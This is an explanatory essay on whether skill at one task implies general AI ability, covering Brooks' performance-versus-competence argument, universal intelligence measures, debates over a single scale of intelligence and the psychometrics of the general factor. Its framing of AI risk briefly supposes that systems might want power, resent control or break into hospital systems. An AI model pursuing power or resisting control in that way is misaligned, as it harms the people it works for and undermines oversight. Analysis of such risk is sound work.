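# Whether Ability at One Task Predicts General Ability, and How to Frame AI Risk

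## The two questions and how they are connected

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can excel at one task and be unable to do others. A person who plays chess at master level can also read a map, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could do nothing except play chess. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, could likewise only play Go. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) add in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that the best chess program could not find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car could not make a legal chess move even with a board in plain view of its camera.

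A narrow system can do only a fixed set of tasks in one domain. Deep Blue is a common example. A general system can do many kinds of task in many kinds of setting, like a person who cooks, drives and argues about politics in one afternoon. "Narrow" describes the range of tasks a system can do, not how well it does them, so a narrow system may beat every human at its task. The difference between narrow and general is also a matter of degree. No finite system could reach every goal in every environment, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, and human beings, the usual standard of generality, would fail at nearly everything they planned to do in the deep sea.

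The first question is what we can conclude about a system's other abilities when it succeeds at one task. The second is how to describe the risk from AI. Some people explain the risk through motives, such as that systems might want power or resent control, while others explain it through what systems can do, without referring to wants. The answers to both questions depend on how well humans serve as a model for machines.

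### From performance to competence

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, has been criticising the inference for a decade. *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017) lists it among the mistakes that spoil forecasts. People hear about a system's performance on a particular task and credit the system with the general competence they would expect of a person who performed that task. Competence here means the surrounding ability and knowledge that, in a person, come with the performance.

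His clearest example is in an Econlib interview, *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Suppose someone whose first language is not English writes good English captions for photographs, including one of people playing frisbee in a park. An onlooker would expect to be able to chat with this person about the weather. The captioner could presumably also say that a frisbee is about 30 centimetres across, and would be puzzled to hear that frisbees are tasty. In 2014 Google showed a program that wrote similar captions, and Brooks thinks many people assumed it had a similar understanding. But the program could not answer any questions. It had no information about what a game was, whether a six-month-old could play frisbee, or whether anyone could throw one three miles.

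Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, makes the bolder claim that a chess program like Deep Blue outperforms every human but has nowhere near human competence at chess itself. Such a program searches a branching tree of available moves, possible replies, replies to those, and so on. It scores the positions it reaches by a rule of thumb and picks the move that leaves the opponent with the worst options. It cannot explain why a move is good except by pointing to the tree, whereas a human player can say what kind of move it is and why such moves tend to work, and can teach this to someone else.

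These examples are well chosen, but they are not measurements. Brooks writes in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* that observers' estimates are usually "wildly overinflated", but he doesn't quantify how often or by how much. Other researchers have since run experiments on what people expect of language models. The examples do show that a system can perform well without having the competence its performance suggests, and that an observer who sees only the performance cannot tell whether the system has that competence.

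### Why the inference works for people

Among people, ability at one task is mostly a good basis for inferring general ability. Brooks, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), attributes this to estimators "that we have all inherited or learned", which work well when we judge other people but badly when we judge other species and machines.

People who score high on one mental test tend to score high on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern of positive correlations with a single variable, the general factor. But a correlation across a population can be a weak guide to how one person will do on one task. The psychologist Phillip Ackerman, writing for the OECD, warns that scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning with non-verbal puzzles, provide no useful information about a person's knowledge and skills for any other task.

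So the inference from chess to maps probably rests on something more ordinary. The observer already knows that the chess master is a person with a human body and some schooling, and nearly every such adult can read a map whether or not they play chess, so the chess adds very little evidence. Similarly, the human captioner must have talked with people about the weather and games while learning English. The observer can't assume this kind of background for a machine. They have only its performance and whatever they know about how the machine produces it. Deep Blue chose its moves by searching through chess positions, which doesn't help with reading a map.

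### The first-step fallacy

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) begins its list of four fallacies about AI with a related mistake, the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. He meant the claim that AI researchers have been inching along a continuum towards true AI ever since their first programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. The monkey does get closer to the moon, but climbing is the wrong way to get there, even with a taller tree.

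Mitchell finds the same reasoning in how people responded to several AI systems. Commentators hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM described its question-answering system Watson as a first step into a new era of computing, and GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator, was called a "step toward general intelligence".

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) describes how the pattern formed in the field's first decade, starting with chess programs. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos produced one that played poor but legal chess on a reduced board and could beat a beginner. A year later Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. The program that Simon then wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. Dreyfus saw the same pattern in machine translation,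 where researchers quickly built a mechanical dictionary and thought a working system would soon follow. Bar-Hillel concluded that they had solved many problems, but only the easy ones.

That history does not wholly favour the sceptics. A computer did become chess champion, as Simon predicted, though thirty years late. Dreyfus called machine translation the field's "most unequivocal failure", but Mitchell lists it among the things made possible by deep learning, the training of many-layered networks on data. Early success at a task can therefore be a first step towards mastering that same task. Dreyfus's argument shows that a forecast lacks support, not that it is false. The chess case is much better evidence about whether ability carries over to other tasks, because the machines that mastered chess gained no other abilities by doing so.

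Russ Roberts, the economist who interviewed Brooks for Econlib, pointed out that sceptics had said a computer would never recognise a face, play good chess or win at Go, and had had to take it back. Brooks replied that they had predicted only that brute-force search would not win at Go, and that AlphaGo had also used other techniques. He added that 200 engineers were supporting AlphaGo when it played the world champion, who had only a cup of coffee. If each new ability takes that much separate work by specialists, one ability is hardly evidence that the next is near. This argument is good if its premise is true, but language models have made the premise doubtful.

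### Why language models reopen the question

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making these predictions one after another. Given the words "The capital of France is", it will continue with "Paris". Because people have written about nearly everything, its training covers many subjects, whereas Deep Blue was designed only for chess. The same model can translate a letter, write computer code and explain a chess opening. It can also answer the questions that the 2014 captioning program could not, such as how wide a frisbee is.

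If the same training produced two abilities, finding one could be some evidence of the other, which was never the case with game programs. Researchers would need to test how strong that evidence is, and the answer may differ from one pair of tasks to the next.

Fluent language is also one of the main cues by which people judge each other's intelligence, so the old mistake is easier to make than before. Wladawsky-Berger, summarising Brooks, observes that we would think a person who gave such impressive answers was really smart, but the models also produce false statements that sound just as plausible. Brooks goes much further in his *Three Laws* essay, saying that language models cannot reason at all, by any reasonable definition of the word. He wrote this about two years into the public excitement over these systems. Other researchers dispute it, and the models have changed a great deal since.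 His point about estimating ability does not depend on this claim, because a model could reason very well and still have gaps that nobody would expect in a person who reasoned that well.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this pattern "strange intelligence". A system with it is superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and even within a single domain it shows real insight but also makes errors that few humans would make. They conclude that language models' ability to score above the human average on IQ tests does not warrant the belief that they match people in general, and that a blunder on something that looks obvious does not on its own show that a system lacks broad ability. Brooks worries almost entirely about overestimation, but someone who sees a model fail a child's puzzle and concludes that it is bad at mathematics is also generalising from one task, which is the error he describes.

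Much of the evidence about language models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. A benchmark might consist of 500 arithmetic problems, with a point for each right answer. Mitchell complains that researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to test. When machines passed the human score on language tests with names like "General Language Understanding Evaluation", journalists wrote headlines saying that computers had outdone people at understanding language. The tests covered only a very limited version of that skill, and many allowed shortcuts, which are statistical patterns in the questions that a system can use to find the right answer without having the skill. A reader who trusts a test's name makes the mistake Brooks describes, even without seeing the system at work.

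### Motives, capabilities and the human model

Describing AI risk requires a few more terms. A capability is what a system can do on a given kind of task under stated conditions. A propensity is what a system tends to do when it could do several things. A language model that could write an insulting letter but answers almost every request politely has the capability to insult and a propensity towards politeness. Both matter more in an agent, a system that works towards a goal through a series of actions and uses the result of each to choose the next. An agent booking a train ticket will look up the timetable, fill in the form, and try a later train if the first one is full.

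Someone who assesses risk through capabilities will ask whether an agent can break into a hospital's computers and how much help it would need, while someone who thinks in terms of motives will ask whether it would want to, probably drawing on what they know of ambitious or resentful people. Propensity belongs partly to each approach. An assessor can record how often a system does something when it has the chance, without assuming that it acts for human reasons.

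The two questions are connected because expecting a machine's abilities to cluster as a person's do is a form of anthropomorphism. The word has several senses, though it usually brings to mind feelings and wishes. The people who overrated the captioning program assumed it knew what a frisbee is, because a person who wrote that caption would know. They need not have thought it had any wishes. An assessor who avoids talk of motives can therefore still rely on the human model, for example by finding that a system plans well and assuming that it must also be good at deceiving people. Describing a system in human terms can also affect how people judge its abilities. Mitchell quotes AlphaGo's developers on the program's "goal" and on what it "thought" about its chances during a match. She allows that they knew this was shorthand, but argues that such shorthand can unconsciously shape even experts'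 ideas of how closely a system resembles human intelligence.

People's beliefs about intelligence also affect which dangers they look for. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a spectrum of opinion. Researchers near one end treat intelligence as a single universal capacity. They tend to see the main risk in superintelligence, a system far beyond humans in practically every domain, and to look for a single way to make AI safe. Researchers near the other end see intelligence as many capacities with no common measure, and expect various threats that each need their own remedy.

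Brooks made a more sweeping claim in his 2015 essay, writing that fears of runaway AI were not even remotely well grounded. He compared them to seeing a more efficient combustion engine and concluding that warp drive was around the corner. The comparison is a good objection to the argument that a system skilled at chess will master everything. It is much weaker where the harm requires only one or two abilities. For example, a system that could find and exploit flaws in software would endanger a hospital even if it could not read a map.

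## What would make intelligence a single quantity

People often compare AI systems as if intelligence were an amount, like length. They call one model smarter than another, or say that models have become twice as capable in a year. Someone who treats intelligence as a scalar, a quantity expressed by a single number, may be making any of three claims, all of which would be true of length. The weakest is that we can rank systems from less to more intelligent. A stronger claim is that the ranking does not depend on arbitrary choices about how much each ability counts. The strongest is that equal steps on the scale mean equal gains, so that a system improves as much from 50 to 60 as from 80 to 90.

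### An example with three abilities

Suppose a test scores three systems out of 100 on writing, mathematics and planning. Each row of scores in the table is a capability profile, which records a system's level on each ability separately. Each of the last two columns reduces that profile to one number.

| System | Writing | Mathematics | Planning | Equal weights | Half the weight on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
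| A | 90 | 40 | 70 | 66.7 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 55 | 65 | 68.75 |
| C | 95 | 85 | 75 | 85 | 85 |

A tester gets the single number by multiplying each mark by a weight and adding the results. With equal weights, A beats B by 66.7 to 65. If mathematics counts for half and the other two abilities for a quarter each, B wins by 68.75 to 60. B leads once the weight on mathematics passes 0.36, with the rest split evenly. The marks don't determine which weights to use. A school looking for a mathematics tutor has a good reason to prefer B, but that reason comes from the job rather than the marks.

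C has the highest mark in every column, so it beats A and B under any positive weights. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. Dominance needs no choice of weights, but it leaves A and B unranked, since each is better than the other at something. It also depends on which abilities are tested. If the test added drawing, and A scored 80 and C only 30, C would no longer dominate A.

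Ranking with equal weights still assumes that ten marks are worth the same anywhere on the scale. Suppose instead that doubling a mark is always the same gain, whether from 20 to 40 or from 40 to 80. The tester should then multiply the three marks and take the cube root, and B beats A by 64.2 to 63.2, although the abilities still count equally. So the spacing of a scale can change the ranking too. C wins either way, because stretching a scale without changing the order of its marks cannot undo dominance.

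### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define one scale of intelligence for every possible system. They compared psychologists' definitions, condensed them into the idea that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals in many different environments, and then expressed this mathematically.

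In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. The player is the agent and the coin-tossing is the environment. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, but an intelligent player would notice if the coins were biased and change the guess.

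The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
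- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight on the environment. It halves with each extra bit, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth.
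- Σ means that we add up the weighted rewards, and Υ is the total.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test will continue with 10. A more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58, but only 10 is marked correct. Legg and Hutter infer that using the razor well is part of being intelligent, and their weights are meant to reward agents for it on average. An environment's complexity does not determine its difficulty, since an enormously complex environment could give the full reward whatever the agent did.

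The formula gives every agent a number and so ranks them, but its weights are the weak point. They depend on the length of the shortest program for each environment, which in turn depends on the choice of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching machines changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expected to be small for reasonable machines. But 20 extra bits would divide an environment's weight by about a million. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, concluded that the measure Hutter had helped propose is "entirely subjective" for this reason. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers ways of singling out a natural machine, for example by requiring that a standard machine can imitate it with a short program, but the standard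 machine must still be chosen.

Dominance does not help here, because Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. For any given agent, some of those environments reward exactly what it does, however foolish.

Other critics object to favouring simplicity at all. Alexander points out in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's performance in the few below that level almost completely determines its score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. No one can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment, so Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a practical test that comes close in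 *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The formula reduces performance in all environments to one number, but it gives no reason to prefer that number to the one we would get with another machine.

### Chollet's measure of learning

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. The calculation has to account for what the system knows at the start (its priors), its experience, and how far the tasks require it to go beyond that experience. Suppose two people with the same starting knowledge, neither of whom has played cards, learn a new game. One plays well after ten hands and the other after a thousand. They end up equally skilled, but the first needed much less practice and so is more intelligent by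 Chollet's definition.

On this view, skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or practice. Deep Blue played better chess than Kasparov, but Legg and Hutter remark that if the rules changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player and Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it. Their own formula partly accounts for learning speed, since an agent that learns slowly collects less reward, but it doesn't account for how much the agent knew to begin with.

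Chollet also doesn't try to cover every environment. He thinks any measure of intelligence applies to a particular range of tasks, and that researchers should compare general AI with humans, with both starting from similar knowledge. This reduces the problem of weights, but someone still has to choose the tasks. If one system learns languages quickly and another learns games quickly, they compare in the same way as A and B. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we ordinarily mean by the word.

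### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025 two prominent AI researchers quarrelled in public about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that it does not. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. He said people are bad at chess, for example, because they lack the memory to search many branches of possible moves.

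Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he described the brain as an approximate Turing machine, whose architecture could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it amazing that humans, who evolved as hunter-gatherers, had invented chess.

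LeCun's side of the argument appeared at greater length a few months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). He and his co-authors want to drop the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) and aim instead for systems that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do useful things that humans cannot. According to The Decoder's article *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, they answer Hassabis by arguing that even an idealised brain could handle only an "infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems.

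LeCun and Hassabis mostly meant different things by "general". LeCun meant the problems that people solve well, and Hassabis meant the problems that a brain could eventually learn to solve. Hassabis's sense does not supply a scale, because all universal Turing machines can compute the same things with unlimited time and memory, so they would all rank equally. To rank them, we would have to compare how much time and data each one needs, which is close to Chollet's question. LeCun's replacement for AGI also depends on how fast a system learns, and it weights tasks by how "important" they are.

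### Realism and pluralism

Oldenburg and colleagues describe a disagreement between realists and pluralists about whether a universal scale of intelligence would measure anything. Realists believe that intelligence is the same computational process in all systems, and they expect science to discover it. Pluralists believe that there are several processes, and that we can understand each only in the environment where it developed. Realists therefore think we can rank systems by how closely they approximate the universal process, while pluralists consider such comparisons impossible or meaningless.

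Pluralists cite desert ants, which find their way home across featureless ground by keeping track of the distances and directions they have travelled. This method suits a desert but would fail badly in a forest, where obstacles get in the way and animals do better with landmarks. A realist can reply that ants and humans are both approximating the solution to the same problem, how to plan a path. Pluralists answer that "path planning" is a description that human observers impose on the ant.

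The ant shows that the best method depends on the surroundings, and a realist can accept this. We could test every animal in both deserts and forests, but we would then have to decide how much the desert counts. Realism doesn't guarantee a single ranking either. Oldenburg and colleagues note that a realist can believe there is an optimal way to turn computing resources into performance and still accept that different systems are best with different resources.

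If pluralism counts every strategy that lets a species survive in its niche as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything. We can reject a single scale without calling all those strategies intelligent. C is better than A at writing, mathematics and planning, whatever processes produce those abilities.

### Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against what they call linear models, which place all intelligent beings, at least roughly, along one line. They begin by defining intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. They conclude that intelligence has many dimensions, because there are a great many kinds of goals and environments, and a system can be good at one kind of goal in one kind of environment and bad at others.

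Their next premise is that no way of dividing up and weighting these goals and environments is uniquely correct. If one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, they say, there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. They add that different abilities are often only weakly related, so a single number loses a lot of information. A real capacity underlying performance in many domains could partly solve the problem, but they doubt that one exists. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who thinks that humans have several more specific abilities, and point to animal species that are brilliant at a few tasks and poor at most others. They conclude that any single scale is an artificial composite that we could just as well have put together differently.

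They expect AI to fit a single scale especially badly because it is a "strange intelligence". An intelligence is familiar to the extent that it resembles ours, either in what it does or in how it does it. An octopus is stranger to us than a dog, and AI is stranger than either because it did not evolve, lacks an animal's needs, and has nothing like a brain. Its abilities therefore need not be correlated as ours are.

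Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is the image classifier, a program that labels pictures. Changes that no human would notice can make it label a picture wrongly. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers were responding consistently to features of the image that people cannot see. Critics have taken the errors as proof that classifiers understand nothing, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel suspect that these critics were assuming a linear model, on which one absurd mistake would place a system far below us. That slightly overstates what a linear model implies, since a person with a high IQ can make silly mistakes without the score losing its meaning. The critics' conclusion would follow only if tasks had a fixed order of difficulty, the same for every system, so that any system that could do a hard task could also do all the easier ones.

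Most of the argument depends on the premise about weights, which is too strong as it stands. Model Y exists for A and B, but no positive weights will put A above C. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for something like this when they say that chess programs are narrower than humans by almost any plausible metric. So their argument works best against rankings of systems with different strengths. How often systems differ in this way depends on how closely abilities correlate, which has to be measured.

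### The comparison with size and fitness

Size has many dimensions too, and we talk about it without difficulty. The newsletter post *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* makes this reply using a satirical paper, "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines". The paper argues that no machine could be larger than a human, since nobody can say whether "larger" refers to height, weight or volume.

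The joke works because many machines, such as lorries, are larger than a human on all of these measures. Whether a tall thin man is larger than a short heavy one depends on why someone wants to know. A person who needs something from a high shelf will rank the two men by height, while a person loading a small boat will rank them by weight.

Physical fitness is a closer comparison, because it consists of abilities. An army can rank its recruits by adding up points for running, lifting and climbing. If it changed how many points each event was worth, some recruits in the middle would swap places, but a recruit who was better than another at everything would still rank higher. The ranking is useful because the army knows roughly what it wants soldiers to do, and it would be useful even if no hidden quantity of fitness produced all the results.

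*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) makes a similar point about AI with imaginary engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer assumes that a single "athletic intelligence" underlies all three sports, and fails because the sports make incompatible demands on the design. Another improves the robot's average performance and succeeds. The authors chose these outcomes themselves, so the story illustrates their view but doesn't test it. They recommend that researchers measure generality, which they first define as expected performance over a distribution of tasks. But choosing how often each task occurs is another way of choosing weights. They also warn that two systems with the same average may behave very differently if one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest.

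The comparison with size and fitness therefore defeats the argument that a quality with many dimensions must be useless or meaningless. It supports rough rankings, particularly when the differences are large or the purpose is clear, but it doesn't show that any weights are privileged. The newsletter post doesn't really need privileged weights, because it defines AGI by dominance, as the point when we can no longer find ways in which AI is less capable than humans. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who helped with the post but disagreed on one point, expects that AI systems, however skilled, will always do some things that look incredibly dumb to us. If he is right, an AI system could become far more capable than people in most respects and never meet the definition.

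### Whether equal steps mean equal gains

We cannot tell from a ranking whether AI progress is exponential or has stalled, because that depends on the size of each gain. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure gives that size. Lewis wants the y-axis, the vertical axis of a graph of progress, to be an interval scale, on which each step is the same amount, as on the Celsius scale. "Twice as capable" requires a ratio scale, which also has a true zero. Celsius has none, so 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C. Lewis thinks most measures of AI are only ordinal, meaning that they give the order of systems but not the distances between them.

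A tester has to get from a score to what the test measures, and from there to what people care about. These steps usually preserve people's ranking but not the size of the gaps between them. A pupil who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but it would be absurd to call the first 50 per cent better. Sprinting is an exception, because the time someone takes to run 100 metres is very nearly what we mean by speed. Football is more typical. Zinedine Zidane was better than an average professional, who is better than an average child in a playground, but there is no natural scale for the two gaps. We can measure how fast each of them runs, but footballing ability does not rise in a straight line with speed, and speed matters more to a winger than to a goalkeeper.

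Lewis finds the same fault in several measures of AI. Elo ratings, which come from chess, convert wins and losses into a scale with real intervals, but those intervals measure differences in the chance of winning. A model that beats another 99.9 per cent of the time on a coding test is not necessarily a thousand times better at coding. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark scores into one number, and its spacing comes from the assumptions of its statistical model.

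Lewis's most striking example is the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If minutes were units of capability, this one update would have been a greater advance than all previous progress in computing. Lewis suspects that the time people need for a task grows exponentially as the task gets harder for them. An exponential rise in the time horizon could then reflect steady improvement in the models. He doesn't claim to have proved this. The data fit both steady and exponential improvement, and he admits that our intuitions about capability might be misleading, just as our ears compress large differences in loudness.

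Lewis thinks we can say something about the sizes of gaps, even without a unit. Most people would agree that Iceland is more democratic than the United States, and that the gap between the United States and North Korea is much larger, although nobody has a unit of democracy. The history of temperature gives him some hope of doing better. Early thermometers disagreed because mercury and alcohol expand differently, and scientists arrived at a proper scale only after a long exchange between theory and measurement. But those thermometers differed only by small distortions and could be checked against fixed points such as the freezing and boiling of water, whereas measures of AI progress differ in the basic shape of their curves and researchers have hardly any fixed points to check them against.

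## Why human test scores correlate

Psychologists have measured correlations between human abilities for more than a century. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores go together. At 1, people's scores on one test would exactly predict their scores on the other. At 0, people who did well on one test would do no better than average on the other, and below 0 they would tend to do worse. Almost all mental tests correlate positively with one another, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. This pattern is the best evidence for treating human intelligence as a single quantity, but several quite different mechanisms could produce it.

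### Spearman's schoolchildren

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported tests on 123 people. Most were pupils at a village school in Berkshire or at a preparatory school that trained boys for Harrow. Spearman measured how finely they could tell apart two tones and, in some groups, two lights or two weights. He compared the results with their examination rankings or with other people's opinions of how clever they were. He asked the oldest girl in the village group, who had known the other children all her life, to grade their common sense.

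Spearman found positive correlations where few people would have expected them. Among the 22 preparatory school boys who took music lessons, skill at telling tones apart correlated at 0.66 with rank in classics and at 0.45 with rank in mathematics. Musical talent correlated at 0.63 with rank in classics but at only 0.40 with telling tones apart. Spearman concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate because they all depend on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", but he deliberately left open what this function was.

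He also claimed that what the sensory tests had in common was identical to what the measures of intelligence had in common. Among the village children, the average correlation between the sensory tests and the ratings of intelligence was only 0.38, but he argued that measurement error had lowered it. He corrected for this using the correlation among the ratings of intelligence, 0.55, and the correlation among the sensory tests, 0.25. This gave 0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25) = 1.02, or practically 1.

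Spearman checked this method by having a man and a woman shoot at the same sequence of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at 0.52, and the correction raised this to about 1, the right value since both were aiming at the same bands. But with only 24 children, the corrected correlation is very sensitive to the correlations used to calculate it. If the sensory tests had correlated with each other at 0.35 instead of 0.25, the corrected correlation would have been 0.87.

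### Extracting a component

The tester who compared systems A and B had to choose how much weight to give writing, mathematics and planning. Principal component analysis instead calculates the weights from the scores. The first principal component is the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people.

Suppose many people take four tests and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. A statistician first rescales the scores so that each test has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, which makes the total variance 4. The statistician then looks for the weighted sum of the scores that has the largest variance. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights would always increase the variance. Since each test is related to the others in the same way, the best weights are equal, so each is ½.

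The statistician then multiplies the table of correlations by the weights. For each test, this gives

1 × ½ + 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × ½ = 1.25 = 2.5 × ½.

The result is the original weight multiplied by 2.5. This multiplier is the component's eigenvalue, which equals the variance the component captures. A quicker calculation is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, which is 62.5% of the total variance of 4. The other three components capture 0.5 each. If the tests were uncorrelated, each component would capture 25%.

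The weights still depend on the battery, the set of tests that people take together. If a battery contained eight vocabulary tests and two arithmetic tests, its first component would mostly reflect vocabulary. The calculation also uses only the correlations, so it gives the same result whatever caused them.

### What later studies found

Psychologists usually estimate the general factor by factor analysis, a related method that separates what the tests share from what is specific to each. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, the general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests. Most of the early evidence came from Western countries, so Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, collected 97 sets of scores from 52,340 people elsewhere. The first analysis produced a single factor in 71 of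 the 97 samples, and a second reduced most of the others to one. On average, the first factor explained 45.9% of the variance.

An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, points out that finding a general factor in every dataset doesn't prove that it is always the same factor. To test that, researchers have to give several batteries of tests to the same people. In *Just one g*, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) gave three batteries, containing 42 tests in all, to 436 adults, mostly twins who had grown up apart and members of their families. The general factors from the three batteries correlated with one another at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

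*Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the study with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries. The general factors correlated at 0.95 or more, except where one of them came from the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which has only four tasks, all very similar. The lowest correlation was 0.77. Jensen (1992) found that general factor scores from the verbal and non-verbal halves of a standard intelligence test correlated at 0.80. Batteries therefore agree best when they contain many varied tests. Two single tests usually correlate far less than two whole batteries do.

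### Thomson's sampling theory

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued from 1916 that tests could correlate in this way without any general ability. Suppose the mind contains 100 independent elements, such as pieces of knowledge and small habits of thought. People differ in how strong each element is, and the strength of one is unrelated to the strength of the others. Each test draws on 60 elements chosen at random, and a person's score is the sum of the strengths of those 60.

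Any element in one test then has a 60% chance of appearing in another, so two tests share 36 elements on average. The shared elements add the same amount to both scores, while the other 24 in each test vary independently. The correlation is the shared fraction, 36/60 = 0.6. Four such tests would have a first eigenvalue of about 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8, or 70% of the variance. An analyst who saw only the scores would find a strong general factor, even though the example was built without one.

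Under Thomson's theory, tests in different batteries would also correlate at about 0.6, just like tests in the same battery, so the batteries' general factors would match almost perfectly. The results of Johnson and colleagues therefore rule out each battery having an unrelated general factor, but not Thomson's theory.

Thomson called Spearman's factor "a mathematical, not a psychological phenomenon". Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of Gs*, replies that Thomson's theory assumes what it is meant to explain away, because if any element can help with any test, the elements are general intelligence cut into small pieces. Tredoux is right that the theory needs elements with wide uses, but the two accounts still differ on what would happen if someone improved. Strengthening a single general ability would raise every score, whereas strengthening the 24 elements that only one test uses would not change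 the other score.

### Mutualism and process overlap

In Thomson's theory, abilities correlate because tests share ingredients. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that they correlate because they help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations and so learns to reason better, and better reasoning helps the child work out what new words mean. The theory, known as mutualism, borrows its mathematics from models of species that benefit one another. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, give the growth of ability i as

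dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ, summed over every other ability j.

- xᵢ is the present level of the ability, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing.
- aᵢ sets the speed of growth.
- Kᵢ is the level that the ability would reach without help, which depends on genes and environment.
- Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i.

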